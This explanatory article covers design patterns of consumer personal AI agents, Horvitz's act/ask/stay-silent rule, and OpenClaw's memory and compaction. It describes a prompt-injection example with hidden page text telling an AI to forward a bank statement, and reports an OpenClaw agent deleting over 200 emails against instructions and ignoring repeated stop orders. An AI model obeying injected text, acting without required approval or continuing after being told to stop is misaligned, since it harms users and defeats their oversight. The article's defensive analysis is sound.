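# Design patterns of consumer personal AI agents: persistence, goal tracking, smart defaults and progressive disclosure

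## What a personal AI agent is, and the four design patterns

A personal AI agent is an AI system that answers a person's questions and also takes actions for them across their apps and accounts. It can read their email, fill in a web form, send a message, book a table or pay for something. The wider term "AI agent" still has no settled definition, according to the *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

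Companies began offering personal agents to the general public on a large scale in 2026. Their customers include people who don't write code and have never had to work out what a program may do with their email while they sleep. Four design choices help make the agents usable for these people: persistence, goal tracking, smart defaults and progressive disclosure. A household chore shows how each one is used.

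### An internet bill, from request to result

OpenAI calls its personal agents dots. Its December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, includes among their everyday uses catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch announcement for its rival agent, also mentions lowering a bill.

Suppose a user who pays $60 a month for internet types, "Watch my internet bill, and if it goes up, find me something cheaper." The software passes this request to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation. In an agent, that continuation can include commands, such as searching the user's inbox for the latest bill. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop repeats until the job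 is done or the agent needs something from the user.

The model works only from the text it has at that moment, called its context window, which is limited in size. The next bill may arrive three weeks later, long after the original conversation has dropped out of the window. So the software saves the instruction and the $60 figure elsewhere and puts them back into the context window when the bill comes. Information that an agent stores and reuses this way is called its memory.

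To see the bill, the agent needs a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that connected apps let ChatGPT retrieve information from tools such as Gmail and Outlook and write back to them. Letting an agent send email is much riskier than letting it read a bill, because an email can commit its owner to something, such as cancelling a contract. Meta lets people choose whether Muse only reads their mail or can also send it.

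Then nothing happens for three weeks, and something other than the user has to restart the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes one such mechanism, OpenAI's Scheduled Tasks, which can run once, repeat on a timetable or after an event, or monitor something for changes. When a bill for $75 arrives, the agent compares it with the stored $60, looks up other providers' prices and tells the user what it found. That message is a proactive action, meaning that the agent sends it without being asked at that moment.

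Suppose the current provider offers $58 a month in return for a twelve-month contract. Accepting would bind the user, so the agent should stop and show an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one specific action. Meta promises such a check before Muse sends an email or makes a purchase. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), before a dot pays for something, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI adds that approval alone does not confirm an order and that the user should check the merchant's own confirmation. Similarly, even after the provider agrees to $58, the job is finished only when the next bill shows that price.

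Afterwards the user can open the activity log, a record of what the agent has done and plans to do. Meta calls its version an audit trail.

Prompt injection can happen at almost any point in this story. A price-comparison page might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's latest bank statement to a stranger. The page's text enters the same context window as the user's request, so the model may follow the instruction as if the user had written it. Meta lists leaked private data and forced actions among the possible results. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that any agent of this kind, however strong its model, will still make mistakes and will sometimes face attacks through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may already be under attack. In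 the internet bill example, the user has a chance to spot the bank statement going out if the agent must ask before it sends email, but not if the user has given it standing permission to send.

### The four patterns

Persistence means carrying information, instructions and unfinished work from one session to the next. Without it, the user has to explain the internet contract again each month and, worse, remember to ask. OpenAI says in its training material that memory reduces repetition because ChatGPT already has the user's preferences. The user can ask "What do you remember about me?" and tell ChatGPT to forget a particular item. Those controls matter because a stored fact can become outdated. An agent that still holds last year's $60 price after the user has moved to a larger package will raise a false alarm.

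Goal tracking goes further than storage because the system keeps a longer-term aim, breaks it into steps, checks progress and follows up. A calendar reminder also persists, but it has no connection to the goal behind it. Many people know what result they want but not how to get it. They would like to pay less, for example, but don't know that a provider may offer a discount to a customer who is about to leave, or when in the contract to ask. For the internet bill, goal tracking turns "find me something cheaper" into watching, comparing, negotiating and then checking the next month's bill for the discount.

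A smart default is a setting or choice that the system makes unless the user changes it, often fitted to that user. It helps people who don't know which settings exist or don't want to spend time on them. The user in the example never said how large an increase is worth a message, or whether a slower connection would be acceptable. An agent might ignore changes under two dollars and, because this household streams a lot of video, leave out slower packages. Defaults can also serve the company. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported in September 2026 that Muse's virtual computer is private to each user by design, but that Meta may by default use the queries people make to its models, with an option to turn this off.

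Progressive disclosure addresses the opposite problem, too many choices at once. The system shows a few basic options first and reveals more features, or asks for more access, only when needed. At first the agent asks only to read email, which is all it needs to find a bill. It asks for permission to send email once it has a letter to the provider ready, when the user can see what the permission is for. Muse users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, Axios reports, so they could let the agent write only to this provider about this contract.

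### The same model in different products

The four patterns are properties of the product, not of the language model. With the same model, one product might answer a question about internet prices, keep no record of it the next day and leave the user to configure everything on a long settings page, while another might monitor the bill for a year. OpenAI uses one model in several products. GPT-6 Astra powered dots when they appeared in September 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show the same model in Codex, its programming tool, and behind an option in ordinary chat. Conversely, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots now route different tasks to different models, some of them much cheaper to run, while the product the user sees stays the same.

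The product designer Polat (2026) and the developer Reece (2026) both argue that design explains Muse's success. Polat writes in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* that every core component had existed for over a year, and that a person could have done everything Muse does six months earlier with some tinkering. Most people will not tinker, however. Reece points out in *Muse's mission* that ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent for longer tasks, already gave each user a comparable computer in the cloud. Hardly anyone knew this, and "Work" was a poor name for a tool that people would use for errands.

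The argument is persuasive about packaging but less so about design alone, because Polat also credits marketing and Meta's advertising income, which lets the company afford to offer a free product. The design also depends on the model, since users will tolerate an interface that seldom interrupts them only if the model seldom makes mistakes. According to Sheasha, Meta trained its model specifically to use tools, follow instructions over long tasks and watch for prompt injection.

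### From Maes to Muse

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the idea of a personal agent in "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (Communications of the ACM, 1994). In a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions, she argued that direct manipulation, in which the user clicks or types to start every task and monitors every event, would have to change if untrained people were to use computers effectively. Brandeis University's lecture notes, *Agents*, quote her term for the alternative, "indirect management", in which the user and the agent both start exchanges. The agent would become competent by learning from its user and from agents that assisted other users.

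Maes expected people to delegate, that is, to give an agent the authority to carry out a task. They would then control their computers more loosely, MIT News reported in 1995. That year she also guessed that her agent-based mail system would become a product within about two years, according to Elon University. It took about thirty years for anything close to the assistant she described to reach the general public.

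Voice assistants came first, with Apple's Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014. Both could set a timer or play a song on command, but they handled most requests without reference to earlier ones. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could hold a long conversation, but at first it kept nothing from one chat to the next, and users had to carry out its advice themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* describes an agent added in July 2025 that had its own virtual computer and could, when asked, plan a breakfast menu and shop for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask* covers Pulse, which followed two months later and sent personalised updates without being asked, but left users to act on them.

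The agents of 2026 do both and keep running. OpenClaw, one of the earliest to spread, keeps its notes in files, and its users set it up themselves. Early in the year Nat Friedman, a senior figure in Meta's AI work, suggested that his colleague Mona Sarantakos try it. She spent a weekend installing it on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and connected her email, calendar and home automation. By Monday morning it had sorted her children's school notices into a briefing for the week. She said in a podcast interview, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), that Muse grew out of that weekend. She also concluded that a consumer version would have to be much safer and simpler to set up.

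### Who offers personal agents, and how many people use them

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. It runs through one conversation and turns goals into plans. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). In November, 凤凰网 reported more than 10 million downloads and said about a quarter of users open Muse every day. If that share refers to everyone who downloaded it, about 2.5 million people use it daily, far fewer than the account total alone would suggest.

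OpenAI introduced dots, AI agents that receive access step by step, on 29 September 2026. Personal accounts at first needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but only paying customers can use dots, so we can infer little about their use from that figure.

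Smaller rivals include Instinct, an invitation-only assistant that people reach by text message. Anthropic made Claude Cowork generally available in April 2026, and Microsoft followed with Copilot Cowork in June, according to i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker*. Both are mainly workplace products, but they raise many of the same design problems as consumer agents.

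### Reliance, autonomy and oversight

Reliance is how much a person accepts an agent's work without checking it. It becomes over-reliance when their own judgement or a check would have done better. For example, someone over-relies if they accept the $58 offer without noticing that it halves the connection speed, when a glance at the terms would have changed their mind. If the offer is good, accepting it unread saves time, so heavy use alone isn't evidence of over-reliance. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) observed that greater accuracy and personalisation could increase both people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives. Greater accuracy is also a sound reason to rely on it more.

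Autonomy here means the user's autonomy, which they keep as long as they choose the goal and the criteria for meeting it, and can easily find other options and refuse. An agent that quietly left out every provider that paid it no commission would fail this test even if it lowered the user's bill. Azhar (2026) argues in *Your agent, whose interests?* that successful digital butlers end up as intermediaries for everything people buy. In a speech quoted by Reece, Zuckerberg said that Meta expects to profit from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions. This gives Meta a motive to steer purchases, but it is not evidence that Muse does so.

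Oversight is the user's ability to see what the agent has done and is about to do, to understand it, and to stop or reverse it while that still makes a difference. A log entry about a new contract is little help if the user first sees it after the cancellation period has ended. More approval prompts do not necessarily improve oversight. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex.

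## LookOut: when an assistant should act, ask or stay silent

An agent watching an internet bill must choose at every step whether to act, ask the user, or stay silent. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out a rule for making this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and researchers working on personal agents still build on it. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start a piece of work. Horvitz tried the rule on the small task of adding meetings mentioned in emails to a calendar.

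### How LookOut worked

Horvitz's assistant, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from sorted examples which words belong to which category. Its first training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

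If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time. It could work out that "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today, and it recognised phrases such as "grab lunch". It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save. When it couldn't find an exact time, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred an assistant that does less but does it correctly, because the user then has little to undo.

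When LookOut judged it moderately likely that the user wanted help, it asked before acting. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "nah". If the user ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also turn the automation off and start LookOut themselves by clicking an icon.

Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they turned to scheduling. People spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading.

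### The rule

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given what the system has observed. Every option has two values, or utilities: one if the user wants the action and one if they don't. An option's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

expected utility = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

LookOut picks the option with the highest expected value. Horvitz rates outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, but only the relative sizes matter, so a very bad outcome can have a negative value.

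Suppose an email proposes lunch on Thursday and the agent could add it to the calendar. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Option | User wants it | User doesn't want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

When the user wants a lunch added to the calendar, asking first is slightly worse than adding it, because they have to stop and answer. Asking about a lunch they don't want added is a nuisance, but a much smaller one than a false entry. Doing nothing still has some value when the user wants the entry, since they can add it themselves.

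Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The agent therefore does nothing when p is below 0.43, asks when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and acts when it is above 0.78. At p = 0.6, asking is worth 0.76, doing nothing 0.64 and acting 0.6.

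Now suppose the action is sending an email that the agent cannot unsend, and sending it wrongly is worth −2 instead of 0. Acting then has an expected utility of 3p − 2, so it is better than asking only when p is above 2.7/2.9, or about 0.93. The lower threshold stays at 0.43, because the value of a wrong action does not affect the choice between asking and staying silent. An agent that is 85% sure should add the lunch without asking but check before it sends the email.

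The best choice also depends on how disruptive a question would be. If the user is driving, any question might reduce the value of asking by a further 0.2, to 0.6 when they want the action and 0.5 when they don't. Asking is then never the best of the three options, so the agent acts above p = 0.625 and stays silent below it. At p = 0.7 it would normally have asked, but now it acts without checking. The rule can therefore produce more unapproved actions when questions are too disruptive, which is a good reason to give the agent a fourth option, waiting.

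Horvitz gives similar examples of thresholds that change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before opening one. When the user is in a rush, missing a chance to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls.

### Why Clippy annoyed people

The Office Assistant, a cartoon helper in Microsoft Office 97, made unwanted offers of help notorious. Its default character was a paper clip that became known as Clippy. Some of the assistant's technology came from Horvitz's earlier Lumiere project, which estimated what help a user might need and how likely they were to mind an interruption. *Lumiere Project* explains that Office used this technology only when the user asked for help. A much simpler set of rules decided when the character would offer a tip unprompted.

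Under its best-known rule, Clippy offered to help with a letter when someone started a document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return. In Hardcore Software's "042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown", Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, considers this trigger the main mistake. Users who accepted got a complicated series of screens whose options mostly went unused, so the offer had little value even for people who wanted help.

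Clippy also repeated its offer however often the user had refused it, the late Stanford professor Clifford Nass writes in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*. If 30% of people who type "Dear" want help, the values in the table make silence worth 0.82 and asking 0.73, so Clippy should have stayed silent even the first time. Each refusal is evidence that p is lower the next time, so after five refusals there is hardly any reason to ask.

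Horvitz had worried in advance that the simple rules would distract people, and he hoped that later versions would use probabilities to decide when to step in. Sinofsky is less confident that this would have worked, because Office had so many commands, and so many decisions to make at any moment, that the artificial intelligence of the time couldn't handle them. Office 97 shipped without the probabilistic approach, so we can't tell who was right.

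Beyond the problem of timing, Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* found that an assistant's label, appearance and manners affect how people respond to it. In an experiment covered by Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy*, people enjoyed a computer game less when their helper had humanlike features, which the researchers attributed to a weaker sense of autonomy. Nass showed 25 people a version of Clippy that asked whether its answer had helped and, if not, encouraged them to send Microsoft an angry email. They loved it, although it was no more useful than the original. Users' affection for an assistant is therefore weak evidence that it speaks at the right moments.

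### Where the probability comes from

LookOut learned to estimate p from the user's behavior. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. This provided personal training data without questionnaires. The initial training set was less realistic because it had equal numbers of messages that did and didn't call for scheduling. If only one message in ten in someone's mailbox is about a meeting, a classifier trained on such a set will tend to overestimate p until it has learned from that mailbox.

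Researchers still have to decide what counts as wanting help. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. About a quarter of the 28,528 recorded events involved an AI chatbot. The moments when people turned to a chatbot are better evidence than invented scenarios, but someone who chose to ask for help might not have welcomed an offer of it a minute earlier.

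Language models can be bad at deciding when to speak. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on records of desktop activity. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, caught almost every occasion for help (99% recall), but most of its suggestions were false alarms (15% precision). DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed almost half the occasions (52% recall). Liu and colleagues then added a much smaller program that estimates a probability for each event, calls the language model when needed and points it to the relevant files. Qwen3-8B's precision rose to 57%, and its recall hardly changed.

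That program runs the language model whenever its estimate reaches 0.5. This is the right threshold for choosing between acting and staying silent only if an unwanted suggestion does exactly as much harm as a missed one. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still making an assumption about utilities. During training, Liu and colleagues also gave less weight to events that called for help, because they were more common than the others. This can produce a good ranking of events, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that eight in ten users would want the suggestion.

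### The same offer, different people

The utilities are harder to observe than p, and they vary from person to person. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *ProAgent*, an assistant for smart glasses that offers help based on what the wearer sees and hears, where they are and how they are moving. Twenty people, with an average age of 24, recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities. They marked when they would have accepted help and what kind. Later they rated the help ProAgent produced from the recorded situations.

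About 85% of participants were positive about the experience and willing to use the system every day, and 75% found it unintrusive, with the rest neutral. However, they were judging examples, and 90% had never used a proactive assistant. Offers that seem harmless in a review session may become annoying when they repeatedly interrupt conversations.

ProAgent's mistakes show that the right action depends on who the user is, even when the camera records the same scene, such as a person looking at a shelf or walking past a bus stop. It offered price comparisons to a user who wanted them for electronics but not for cheap everyday goods. Other participants thought the comparisons felt like advertising, or preferred to check prices themselves. ProAgent also announced bus times at stops that people seldom used.

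ProAgent deals with this by storing spoken feedback together with the place and situation. If a user complains about being given bus times at one stop, ProAgent no longer gives them there but can continue reminders elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that these learned preferences reduced false alarms by 5.8%.

The participants also disliked vague questions about whether they needed help, and preferred something concrete, such as a train's arrival time. Asking, the middle course in the table, can therefore be less considerate than it appears. "Can I help?" interrupts users and leaves them to work out what help they need, whereas they can immediately use or ignore a message such as "Your train leaves in four minutes".

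Another finding complicates any estimate of p. Some participants did not mark a moment as one for help but accepted help once they saw what it was, such as a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time. They had no settled wish for the system to predict, and their answer depended partly on what it offered.

LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Lumiere's prototype had a simpler control, a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". Most people can use a slider, but a single one treats every action alike. A person may be happy to let an agent edit their calendar freely but not send email. Users who never change the settings will get the company's defaults.

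### Doing less, or doing it later

LookOut chose whether to act, ask or stay silent while the user had a message open. Today's agents can also prepare work without applying it, or complete it while the user is away. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) asked 30 students and professionals to judge such choices in 14 written scenarios. All of them already knew about AI agents.

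Oh and colleagues call the first choice "intervention depth", meaning how far the agent goes without the user. The agent can prepare material, suggest a change, or carry the change out. In 88.3% of comparisons between two agents that did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's preferred depth.

In one scenario, a user taking an evening language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session. On day two the agent asks, and the user agrees. On day four it books a 15-minute session without asking and reports it afterward. The session fits the calendar and covers the right material.

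In the scenarios that unfolded over a week, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's preference, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started respecting it. One agent behaved well, then overstepped, then behaved well again. Participants' trust in it fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though they rated its last action as highly appropriate.

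This exposes two weaknesses in a simple use of Horvitz's rule. First, it treats each decision separately. If an unapproved calendar entry makes the user more suspicious for the rest of the week, the value of a wrong action should include that loss, and may be well below 0 even if the entry itself does no damage. Second, it doesn't account for explicit instructions. An instruction such as "Always ask me" has to override the calculation, so the agent in the language-class scenario could have been 99% sure that the user wanted the session and still have been wrong to book it.

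Current models often get the depth wrong. Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of language model and agent software over simulated weeks. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model overall, matched the simulated user's preferred depth only 52.4% of the time, yet the AI judges gave it 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable. A company that relied on such judges to measure trust would miss much of what bothered the human participants.

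Participants accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, but in 97.8% of cases when the agent worked during the user's inactive hours, even if the result needed correcting the next morning. Even when immediate help required only ten minutes of review and put no deadline at risk, 64.4% of answers favoured doing the work later. Participants only read about the interruptions, but the gap between the first two figures is too large to dismiss.

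But help can also come too late. Participants in the ProAgent study marked the periods in which help would be acceptable, which lasted 2.8 minutes on average, and a bus reminder is useless once the bus has gone. Horvitz's calculation can include waiting as another option with its own two values. If an assistant finds a cheaper internet contract at three in the afternoon, the user loses almost nothing by hearing about it in an evening summary, unless the offer ends at five.

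### What a limit on questions gains and loses

A designer who doesn't trust these estimates can cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (October 2026) tested such caps, which they call interruption budgets, in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. Eight language models handled retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Confirmations required by a task's rules did not count toward the budget. Once an agent had used up its budget, it had to continue without further answers.

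Zhang and colleagues score how much of the user's attention each question takes. Every question gets one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. To check this measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with more points to be more tiring 75% of the time.

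Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average and scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks. Limits had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Points of task score lost | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of their total score, but this overstates how well the limits work, because agents that ask nothing already earn much of that score. The last column is a fairer measure, and it shows that agents limited to a single question lose about half the benefit of asking. Still, the questions that unlimited agents asked beyond a limit of three added only 1.8 points per unit of attention. A user who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention is better off with the three-question limit.

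A fixed limit on questions ignores differences in how well agents ask them. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5, so limiting both to one question would make little sense. In the shopping tasks, each user had about seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit discovered only 31.1% of them, so improving their questions mattered more than reducing the number.

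When agents checked each planned question against a record of the user's earlier answers, attention cost fell by a further 12.7% and the score hardly changed. Without the record, the same check gave worse results than a plain budget at the same attention cost, because the agent couldn't tell which questions the user had already answered.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method similar to Horvitz's rule, in which the agent asks only if the expected information justifies interrupting the user. It did not reduce the burden on users, and the task score fell by two points. Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut attention cost by only 16%. The hard cap worked better because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of a question's value. The problem is with the estimates more than with the rule, but developers have to use the estimates available.

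A cap on questions can be dangerous when an action is irreversible. For the email that can't be recalled, with p at 0.85, asking is worth 0.785 and is clearly best if the agent can still ask. If it has no questions left, sending is worth 0.55 and doing nothing 0.49, so under the rule it sends an email that has a 15% chance of being wrong. The cap should therefore apply to clarifying questions but not to approvals for actions that the user can't undo. The agent should still request few of these approvals, because users may start approving them by reflex.

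## OpenClaw: an agent that keeps running and keeps its notes in files

An instruction such as "always ask me" protects a user only if the agent still has it when it needs to ask. That may be hours later, when the instruction may no longer be in the context window. OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent, shows how software can keep instructions and unfinished work over time, and how it can lose them.

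The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It drew wide attention in late January 2026, after a post on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. *Agents Unleashed* reports that early users had it manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) reports that many also use it to write code. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented one and sends text to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It talks to its user through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

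### A day of watching for school emails

As a simple first job for the agent, OpenClaw suggests watching a parent's inbox for emails from their children's school and sending a Telegram message when homework is due or an activity needs preparation. Suppose a parent sets this up on Monday evening.

When a new session begins on Tuesday morning, OpenClaw places several text files in the model's context window. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists them. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md sets the agent's tone, USER.md describes the user, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. The parent can open and edit them all. The standard AGENTS.md explains their purpose to the model: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." OpenClaw shortens very long files, so a rule deep inside one may never reach the model.

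OpenClaw uses a timer, called a heartbeat, to start the model when nobody is typing. Every 30 minutes by default, the software sends the model a fixed message with instructions to follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md and not to revive tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a short code, which the software discards without showing the user anything.

At three o'clock the inbox contains an email about a costume that a child needs by Thursday. The model issues a command to read the email, then writes a short alert. OpenClaw delivers the alert through Telegram if the parent has chosen Telegram as the destination. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that by default the check runs but sends no message to an outside app. This default prevents unwanted messages, but a beginner may think the agent isn't working.

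AGENTS.md also includes advice on when to contact the user. The agent should do so when a calendar event is less than two hours away, and stay quiet between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless something is urgent. Horvitz's LookOut calculated whether an interruption was worthwhile, whereas OpenClaw gives the model rules of thumb in plain English and lets it decide.

Finally, the model adds a line to that day's notes, such as "Costume due Thursday, told parent at 3 p.m." Without this line, a new session might send the same alert again. Every few days the agent should reread its daily notes, copy anything worth keeping into MEMORY.md and remove anything outdated. Because MEMORY.md can contain personal information, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes an instruction to load it only in direct chats with the agent's owner.

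These checks cost money because each heartbeat is a full run of the model. If OpenClaw sends the whole conversation each time, one check can use about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 48 checks a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens. Starting each check in a fresh session reduces its use to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day.

A fresh session has no conversation history, so it lacks anything the parent said in chat that the agent didn't write down. Another setting loads only HEARTBEAT.md, which leaves out the other files, including AGENTS.md and its rule against running destructive commands without asking. If a user turns on both settings to save money, the agent checks the inbox with very few of their rules loaded.

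### What compaction can lose

When a long conversation fills the context window, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones word for word. This is called compaction. The language model that runs the agent usually writes the summary. The full conversation remains on disk, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, but the model no longer receives the older messages. Users see no notice of this unless they turn notices on.

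Suppose the parent writes, "Draft replies to the school, but don't send any until I've read them." By Wednesday the conversation includes sixty emails and several drafts. The summary might read, "The user wants help replying to the school. Three drafts are finished." This is accurate but omits the restriction, so the model no longer has any indication that it should wait for the parent to read the drafts before sending them.

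Prohibitions are especially easy to lose this way because they are short and following them leaves no trace in the record of work done. OpenClaw can reduce the risk by having the model save important notes to files just before compaction, but the model still has to recognise what is important. OpenClaw also preserves technical identifiers exactly by default, but these are easier to recognise than prohibitions, which users can phrase in many ways.

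### How Summer Yue's agent deleted her email

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

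The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and her screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands had the comment "Nuclear option", followed by a plan to trash every email in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old.

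Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer hosting it, and shut down all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue said the main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Her explanation fits the way compaction works, but confirming it would require the summary that the model was working from. It also explains why the test had been misleading. The small inbox had never triggered compaction, so the weeks of good behaviour that led Yue to trust the agent were weak evidence of how it would behave after compaction.

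A lost instruction explains why the deletion began, but not why it continued after three new orders to stop. OpenClaw already recognised certain stop phrases and acted on them without leaving the decision to the model. A few days later, it extended the list to include "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, "do not do that", and stop words in other languages including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic (OpenClaw, 2026). Some of Yue's messages had therefore probably reached the model as ordinary text, if they reached it in time at all.

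The phrase must still be the entire message, so a panicking user who writes "stop, those are my tax emails" may not stop the agent. A stop button avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the user's wording.

### Where to keep a rule

Yue's rule existed only in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. Writing it into AGENTS.md would have been safer, because OpenClaw loads that file separately from the messages it summarises. But the file doesn't enforce rules, and the model may still break one when it conflicts with a long task.

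A rule enforced by the software works even if the model loses track of it or fails to follow it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a check that happens after the model issues a command and before the computer runs it. In the "ask" mode, commands on the user's approved list run immediately and all others wait for the user's permission. If OpenClaw can't reach the user, it refuses the command by default. If Yue's agent had needed this permission to delete email, it would have had to wait for her approval even with no memory of her instruction.

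OpenClaw, however, leaves this protection off by default. As of October 2026, it runs commands on the user's own computer without checking them against an approved list or asking first. This suits experienced users who want long jobs to finish unattended. For anyone who never opens the settings, "ask first" is only an instruction in a text file, which the software does not enforce.

Turning the check on isn't always enough either. A user who is tired of approving every search might add their mail program to the approved list. But a program that can search email can often delete it too, and an entry that names only the program allows both. OpenClaw lets users restrict an entry to particular arguments, the words that follow the program's name in a command, but this requires some knowledge of how the program works. Connecting the agent to an account that can only read email is simpler. The agent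 then can't delete any email, regardless of what the model has forgotten or what the user approves by mistake.

### Correcting an agent partway through

Users often want to change a task without abandoning it. When a user sends a message during a task, OpenClaw now adds it to the work in progress by default. It checks for new messages before it calls the model again and before it starts the next command, but it doesn't interrupt a command already running.

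How soon a correction takes effect therefore depends on how much each command does. If the agent deletes emails with one command each, "not the ones from my bank" can take effect after a single deletion. If it has started one command that loops through the whole inbox, the correction arrives only after the loop has finished. Users can choose a setting that makes any new message abort the current run.

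OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), released in September, lets users on some connections to OpenAI's models correct the work while the model is still responding. It also resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but less welcome when the user shut the program down to stop the task. An agent that resumes work should distinguish accidental interruptions from deliberate ones, and ask the user if it can't tell.

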